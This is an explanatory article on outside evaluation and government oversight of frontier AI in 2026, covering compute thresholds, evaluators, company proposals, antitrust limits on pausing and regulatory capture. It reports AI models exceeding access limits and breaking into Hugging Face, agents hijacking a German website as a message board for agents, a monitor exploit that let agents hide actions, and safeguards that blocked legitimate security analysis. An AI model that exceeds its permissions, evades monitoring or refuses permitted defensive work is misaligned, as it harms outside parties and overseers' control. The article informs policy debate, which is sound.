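# Third-party evaluation and government oversight of frontier AI development

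## What are frontier models, and who checks them?

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, outsiders examine the most capable AI models and the companies that train them, called developers. In government oversight, governments set rules for developers and make sure they follow them. Both practices are only a few years old. Developers still do most of the testing themselves, and outsiders who see a model before its release mostly do so because its developer has agreed to it.

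A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a blood test, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. There is no agreed cutoff for the category. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Under that definition, a model that doesn't change eventually leaves the category as better models are released.

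Lawmakers have mostly preferred to define frontier models by the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can check before training starts. This is called a compute threshold. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any used to modify the model later. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower figure, 10^25, but Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that developers there may argue that their model is less capable than the figure suggests. A capability threshold instead depends on what the model can do, so someone must test the model first. The two kinds of threshold can give different results, because an efficient developer may reach the frontier with less computing than the legal figure,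 and an inefficient one may exceed that figure with a mediocre model.

### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer runs the model over a broad range of text and other data and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Later, the developer rewards useful answers and successful actions (reinforcement learning) and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during this process. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusals. Testers want these because they can't learn much about a model's knowledge of virology if it refuses to discuss viruses.

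Before a model's public release, the developer's own staff use it for research, coding and safety testing, a stage called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes some figures on its length from the developers' own documents. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, when only a small set of cybersecurity partners received it. The figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, but this is how long METR, an outside evaluator, had the model before release, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer.

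A model at this stage can be riskier than the one customers eventually get. It may have access to the developer's code, training systems and security controls. It may also run with weaker safeguards, the measures that limit harm, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on who can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) singles out internal deployment as an area where the public and policymakers have especially little information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that its governance "appears absent", but SB 53 now requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

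A developer may release a model to a few partners, put it in a chat application, sell access through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model), or publish the weights for anyone to copy. It cannot take back published weights. Developers also keep changing models after release, which is why Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assessment may become misleading within days or weeks.

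Someone could check a model at any of these points, but until recently nearly all the deeper outside checks fell just before release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that most third-party evaluations have tested checkpoints through an API, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Checks at other points are newer:

- During training, a developer can let outsiders examine a model before it is finished. The idea appears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), as a way to catch threats earlier, and OpenAI agreed to a version of it in November 2026.
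- During internal deployment, an embedded evaluator can work inside the company for weeks or months. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools).
- After release, anyone with an account can probe the public version. Government testers do this too. As OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts, a US government team attacked the released ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using.

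The timing of tests matters. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

### Who does the testing

Testing of a frontier model is first-party when the developer does it, second-party when a government does, and third-party when another outside body does. Developers know their models best, and some say this lets them get better performance from a model in a test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that claim and the objection that a company has a conflict of interest when it designs tests that may count against its own product. Governments have secret information, for instance about weapons, that they will not share with private testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry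 body, says that third-party testers can apply methods of their own choosing and add staff where a developer is short of them.

The literature does not number these parties consistently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "second party" for a contractor the developer engages, and counts only researchers with no such tie as third parties. Policy writing tends to use "third party" more broadly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses one umbrella term for every kind of outside assessment, including assessment by a government body that approves models. In this broad sense, "third-party evaluation" covers any outside examination of a model or its developer, public or private.

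Two bodies carry out most government evaluations of frontier models. One is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, and developers frequently supply it with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), but most documents about it use the older name. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests models and issues technical guidance, most recently on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training, as Daws (2026) describes in *AISI outlines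 priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

The private evaluators are small and specialised. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, studies how far models can act on their own and whether a developer's monitoring would catch them misbehaving. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce builds methods for examining model behaviour and checks developers' own tests for gaps. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, including during training. SecureBio focuses on biological risk. The first four signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 for access to its internal systems, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

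### What they look for

Most proposals for overseeing frontier AI concentrate on a short list of severe risks. Anthropic (2026), in a framework it published for lawmakers in June, names four:

- Biological weapons: a model gives someone the expert help needed to make or release a pathogen.
- Cyberattacks: a model finds and exploits flaws in software, for a human attacker or on its own.
- Loss of control: a model escapes the control of its developer or user, for example by disabling the monitoring meant to catch it.
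- Automated AI research: models do the work of AI researchers. Its far end is recursive self-improvement, in which models build more capable successors with less and less human work.

The first three risks are fairly settled. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists them, adding chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to biological ones. So does SB 53, which also sets a severity threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fourth varies more. SB 53 does not include automated AI research among the events it counts as catastrophic. The European code of practice and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's own document on managing such risks, both include harmful manipulation of people. Automated research injures nobody directly, but Anthropic includes it on the ground that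 it could accelerate or amplify the other three.

One kind of check is a capability test, which measures what a model could help someone do without safeguards. Delaney and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic had three groups work on a virology protocol. One group used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview, one used an older Claude model, and one had no AI help. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of what the model adds.

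A safeguard test checks whether the protections hold. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to try to defeat the system that monitors the company's AI agents. They found an exploit that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

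An audit is a check on the company. The auditor asks whether the developer follows its stated procedures or a legal standard: whether it ran the tests it promised to run, say, and whether the right people saw the results before the release. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party for such an audit every year. OpenAI's blueprint keeps the two jobs apart in the same way, with a yearly audit by a private firm and a separate CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. (Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to include testing the systems as well.)

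These checks cannot replace one another. Capability tests help assess a developer's argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm. Once a model is strong enough to do such harm, the argument has to rest on safeguards, and a low score on last year's capability test no longer supports it. Both arguments depend on the developer having done the work it describes, which only an audit checks directly.

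Most of what outsiders know about this comes from three kinds of document that developers publish. A safety framework sets out how the developer assesses severe risks and decides on training and release. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was first published in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A system card accompanies a particular model at release and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report covers the developer's models together, including those used only internally, and is published periodically; Anthropic's proposal to lawmakers would require one at least every six months. The framework contains promises that an auditor can hold the developer to, while system cards and risk reports are the developer's own account of the results. Frameworks and system cards began as voluntary practices, but since January 2026 SB 53 has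 required large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, much of what a system card contains.

The voluntary period has ended, but it explains why much outside testing still depends on a developer's consent. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that included testing by internal and outside experts before release. Britain and the United States then set up government institutes to do some of this testing. The American institute, the forerunner of CAISI, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The two institutes later jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with the two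 companies to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Several states have also passed laws, and under the White House accord of 2026 developers have agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls.

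## Why do some developers ask to be overseen?

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each asked the US government for binding rules on frontier models. Anthropic had already supported state transparency laws. OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked the state to make that law stricter, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A month later OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned in December (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

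The two companies give several reasons, some much better than others. If taken seriously, a few of these reasons would justify more oversight than the companies propose.

### What each company wants

Three chief executives published detailed proposals for AI oversight in the summer of 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) matches each to an existing regulator. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory third-party testing for every model above a compute threshold and a government power to block models that fail.

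Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices US brokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Reviews could later become a condition of entering the market. If the body found major risks, it could also coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Of the three plans, this one is the closest to self-regulation, at least at first.

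Sam Altman of OpenAI envisioned a US-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and give those that comply access to frontier models. Within the US, OpenAI would rely on the yearly audits and CAISI evaluations in its June blueprint.

The other large companies have been less specific. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Hassabis's idea "important", a comment that does not commit Microsoft to anything. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, praised the Hassabis plan and in September endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.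 Withholding capabilities from the public would not reduce the risks of using them inside the companies.

In July, Axios heard that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was writing a memo too. Reuters reported later that month that Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 under the White House accord. The accord is voluntary, so signing it is not evidence that Meta or Nvidia wants a law.

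### Judging one's own work

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model faces delay and extra cost, and a rival may release something in the meantime, so it has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. Lehane concedes that frontier labs "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and wants independent verification instead. Amodei worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both. The financial stakes are large. Both men's companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

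This argument is hard to fault, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't fully follow it. Under the blueprint, CAISI would test a model and recommend changes, but the developer, which has a stake in the result, would still decide whether to release it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. But it would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, which would make the findings more embarrassing to ignore. Amodei's plan would take the release decision away from the developer in the worst cases.

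The companies' second argument is that outsiders know too little, which makes a conflict of interest more damaging. OpenAI wrote in June that policymakers have limited visibility into progress towards recursive self-improvement and into whether safeguards are keeping up. What has come out since then supports the point. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The agents had also used more than ten other websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. On the day Lehane's post appeared, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking an outside system during a test.

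OpenAI's requests changed as these incidents came out. Its June blueprint would have required companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a rule with that wording could easily have failed to cover them. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. In September Lehane repeated another of the company's California requests, for a requirement to promptly notify in writing any organisation whose systems a model had breached during development.

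Outsiders' ignorance can also be a reason not to regulate, because people who know little about a technology tend to write poor rules for it. Amodei credits this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek and says it persuaded Anthropic for some years. The company supported laws that made developers disclose their tests, hoping that lawmakers could use the evidence to write more targeted rules later. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to go further. The reasoning is coherent, but it assumes that developers have disclosed enough for lawmakers to learn from, and the German case casts some doubt on that.

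Even a candid company can change its mind. OpenAI wrote that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". The clearest example is its competitor Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Amodei sees some value in being able to revise a promise. He describes fixed lists of safety requirements to which a company may devote 95% of its compliance effort with little benefit, while the main risks turn out to lie elsewhere. A company can correct such a list quickly, unlike a legislature. But a company can also drop a useful requirement once it becomes expensive, and outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of change it has made.

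Legislators can weaken laws too. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the European Union agreed to scale back its AI Act after years of complaints that the law had stifled innovation. Still, legislators have to make such changes in public, and in the meantime the law binds the companies' competitors.

### The race, and the law against calling it off

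Two developers may race even if both would rather slow down together. If one slows, the other can take the lead by continuing, and if one races, the other loses by slowing, so each races whatever the other does. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that this can happen without anyone being cynical. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals has one more reason to stay ahead of them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

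In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) bases his case for oversight mainly on the race between AI companies. He was persuaded because AI models were speeding up the creation of their successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets without being asked to. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but commercial competition pushes the other way. He proposes first embedding evaluators in every frontier company, so that they could confirm that rivals were keeping their word. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

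Competition does not always prevent developers from adopting safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, without waiting for other companies to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" that works partly through hiring. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices won them over, and those companies often become interested in the practices. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, Altman said that OpenAI would have them too. Rivals evidently do copy safeguards when the burden is small compared with losing the lead. Competition is therefore a strong reason for a company not to slow down alone for long, but a rather weak reason not to test a model properly.

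An agreement among developers to slow down together may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn some kinds whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

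Safety may not work as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better outcomes. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, whose victims would mostly be people with no dealings with the companies. Even so, the companies would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

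The legal risk also rises as the pause becomes more useful. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge in court, but the race continues. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another's product. A formal pact with notification, verification and penalties would be the most likely to hold, but those features would also give a plaintiff evidence of the agreement and its terms.

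*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies reached their agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself. The case will presumably depend largely on whether public praise for an essay counts as an agreement, since such praise commits nobody to any particular limit.

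Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Past and present antitrust officials mostly thought the waiver unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and that Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

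Some of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of cooperation as one. Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and labs that want to warn one another about a dangerous flaw can cite that statement. According to Mondaq, the statement does not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is the kind of agreement that would end a race.

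Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. One of the Chamber's experts, who opposed any exemption, also preferred regulation in advance. Antitrust law therefore strengthens the case for binding rules over a deal among the labs. It also does not restrain foreign rivals. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and Chinese state media answered that the proposal was a reaction to Chinese competition. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily* comparing the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

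### Government secrets and public trust

OpenAI's blueprint also argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in cyber defence and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that no company can replicate. A company cannot judge how close a model's answer comes to a secret weapon design that its staff have never seen. This is a good reason for the government to test models' weapons knowledge and hacking ability. It is less relevant to loss of control, because testing whether a model evades its monitors does not require state secrets, and the developer and its outside evaluators are better placed to do it.

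Using that knowledge in a test also requires resources. The same blueprint recommends that Congress give CAISI permanent status, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers, and advises adding new duties only as the staff and funding arrive.

OpenAI has used the argument to oppose state oversight as well. In July, Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts who have access to classified systems, and that states should avoid "mission creep". Under the June blueprint, federal law would displace state laws on the same frontier risks once a national framework exists. By September Lehane had softened his position somewhat. He endorsed California's SB 813, which sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, though he still preferred that Congress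 do this.

The companies' last argument concerns trust. Lehane writes that technical leadership will matter little if people and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and calls strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for widespread adoption. Of the companies' arguments, this one most obviously serves their own interest, which makes it easier to believe that they mean it. But Lehane offers no evidence that outside testing would make people trust AI more. The argument also carries a danger, because a company that wants trust will value a certificate, and a lenient examiner can issue one just as a strict examiner can.

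Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem. He argues that people worry because the risks are real, and that their worry is democratic accountability working as it should. Accountability is a sounder basis for oversight, because it would still apply if testing made people more nervous. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that choices about the pace of AI belong to the public. OpenAI wrote that no single lab, company or special interest should make them. Many critics agree, and ask why the labs should be drafting the rules.

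### Who would the rules favour?

Economists and politicians have long suspected that a leading company may welcome regulation because it can afford to comply and newcomers can't. When this happens, critics speak of regulatory capture, in which the regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. Semafor reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The article also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who objects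 to commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, a firm that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's additions to SB 53 would require more safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which small developers would struggle to pay for. OpenAI made a similar argument a year earlier, when it opposed state requirements and told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. According to The Next Web, a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's list of proposed requirements.

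*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes a harsher version of this argument. It says pacing would let loss-making labs cut their spending on training without fear of being overtaken, and compares the plan to the government-backed cartels of the 1930s. This motive fits some labs better than others. Karpf says Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and leads the race, and a leader might instead want a slowdown to keep its lead.

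According to the article, rules that discouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might remove a defence as well as a danger. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, Claude's safeguards blocked the cybersecurity work, and the company had to use GLM, an open-weight model without such restrictions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to the charge of regulatory capture. Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and insists that frontier safety policy should not become an indirect policy on open weights. OpenAI also signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. In August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage, and that whether regulation helps or harms ordinary people depends on its content (Fortune,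 2026).

Limiting the rules to the largest labs protects a start-up with a small model more than a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would meet the full cost just as it began to compete. Open-weight developers have a further problem that exempting small firms would not solve. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier, and a rule requiring developers to monitor or withdraw their models would in practice forbid publishing the weights.

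None of this shows that the rules are unnecessary. Aviation regulation also makes it hard for amateurs to build airliners. Kimura thought that OpenAI's proposals might protect both the company's position and the public. The suspicion of capture is a good reason to have people other than the leading labs write the thresholds and standards, but it does not weaken the earlier arguments about conflicts of interest and secrecy.

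### The harms that the proposals leave out

A recruitment tool may reject applicants because of their race. A chatbot may disclose somebody's medical history or help a fraudster imitate a relative's voice. These harms affect people one at a time, and none would come near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Amodei's plan covers four severe risks, and OpenAI's federal framework is similarly narrow. Testing whether a model helps with pathogens doesn't show how it treats job applicants, but a buyer could easily take "independently evaluated" to cover both.

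The companies chose this narrow scope deliberately. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model only over the four risks, with protections against political favouritism, because a government that could block a model on any ground could punish a developer it disliked. OpenAI wants to spare researchers and small firms. Both companies address some other harms separately. Amodei calls for help for workers who lose their jobs and for limits on the bulk purchase of personal data for government surveillance. OpenAI has endorsed a California bill on chatbots for children, which includes independent audits.

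Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has also argued that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books", in remarks reported by Mondaq. That is a fair answer where someone enforces those laws, but a weaker one where the victim cannot tell that a model made the decision. In those cases, outside testing could help as much as it does with weapons. The best way to meet the objection is to add checks for everyday harms alongside the frontier rules, rather than widen the power to block a release, which would bring back the danger that Amodei describes.

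### Do the companies do what they ask for?

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had long warned of extreme risks, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments. The Next Web reported that month that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

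Dropping the promise to stop alone does fit Anthropic's argument about racing. In an essay that Felstead quotes, the company said that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that believes this has little reason to keep such a promise. But the promise had been one of the few limits on Anthropic's conduct that did not depend on its rivals, and without it the public must wait for an agreement that antitrust law discourages and no government has brokered.

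Amodei defended Anthropic's record in November, writing that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, though it has made many mistakes. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He pointed to steps Anthropic has taken alone, including its embedded evaluators. He added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely.

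That last assurance is hard to rely on. Anthropic wrote in its own essay on pausing that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Amodei's assurance names no trigger, and the company would be the judge. The embedded evaluators are a more solid commitment because outsiders can see whether they are there, but they are a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than a halt would be.

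OpenAI's record has similar gaps. In April 2026 it supported a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Two months later, in its blueprint, it opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". The positions are compatible, since a limit on liability need not be a blanket one, but they are in tension. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules, while the company endorses state bills in California. The Next Web notes that the money is Brockman's own, not the company's.

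OpenAI says it reconsidered some California bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This is plausible, since the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks before, but a company would also want to say this after such an embarrassment, with a share sale ahead. Lawmakers don't need to decide which motive was stronger. They can hold OpenAI to the requirements it has now publicly endorsed, which would bind the company even if it changed its mind again.

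## How can rules keep pace with the models?

A legislature that writes rules early for a new technology has to guess which dangers will matter, and it can easily guess wrong. If it waits until the dangers are obvious, the technology may be so widespread, and its makers so powerful, that the rules change little. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

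Rules for frontier AI can come too early or too late. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought models might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or misbehave on their own, but could not tell what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have required paperwork about the wrong things. But Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in that time.

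The gap between the pace of rules and the pace of AI development may be growing. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is rough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a sceptical programmer, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and objects that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even at 1.3 times the earlier speed, if Congress spent two years on a bill, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than two and a half years.

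### From disclosure to speed limits

One way to handle the dilemma is to start with rules that help whichever risks turn out to be real, then add stricter ones as evidence arrives. Anthropic's own requests are an example of this approach. In 2025 the company backed disclosure laws, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Lawmakers can write a disclosure rule without knowing which danger will come first.

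The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview convinced Amodei in the spring of 2026 that models had become strategically important to whole countries, and in June he asked for mandatory testing in four areas of risk. He wrote that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" if models came to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials, but that lawmakers should first deal with the dangers already emerging.

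On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The first three build on what he had asked for in June, while the other two would slow AI development.

This approach has probably spared Anthropic from supporting some bad early rules, but each request reaches lawmakers after the event that prompted it. Amodei wrote in June that policy was at least a year behind, and according to Tech Trenches, his proposed speed limit still has no bill text, sponsor or committee. Tech Trenches also describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill was much weaker than what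 Amodei publicly asked for six weeks later.

Disclosure laws also do less to inform later rules if companies write documents specially to comply with them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic produced a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if it needs to, write one document to comply with the law and run itself by another. Even if the two documents don't contradict each other, a lawmaker who reads only the legal one may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

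### Which developers should the rules cover?

Any rule for frontier developers must define who counts as one. Anthropic proposed a two-part test in June. The developer must build models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, a figure that would rise with inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

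Three invented firms show how this works.

| Firm | Largest training run | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | $1.6 billion | Yes |
| Birch | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $90 million | $400 million | No |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | $4 billion | $2 billion | No |

Alder is a young laboratory with rich investors and hardly any customers. The rules cover it because it meets the compute test and its research spending makes up for its low revenue. Without the spending test, a laboratory could train some of the world's strongest models and stay outside the rules until it began to sell them.

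Birch also passes the compute test but falls below both financial thresholds. Anthropic's test exempts it to spare small firms the cost of compliance. But Birch's model may be nearly as capable as Alder's, and the harm a hacker could do with it doesn't depend on how much Birch earns.

Cedar is by far the richest of the three, but the rules don't apply to it because its largest training run falls below 10^25 operations. If Cedar's engineers are good, its model may be better than Alder's. The money tests would keep exempting small firms for years, but the compute test depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, which is falling quickly.

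### How a compute threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained today would take a sixth of the compute in one year and a thirty-sixth in two. Alder could rebuild its 5 × 10^25 FLOP model next year, just as capable, with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold in the compute test.

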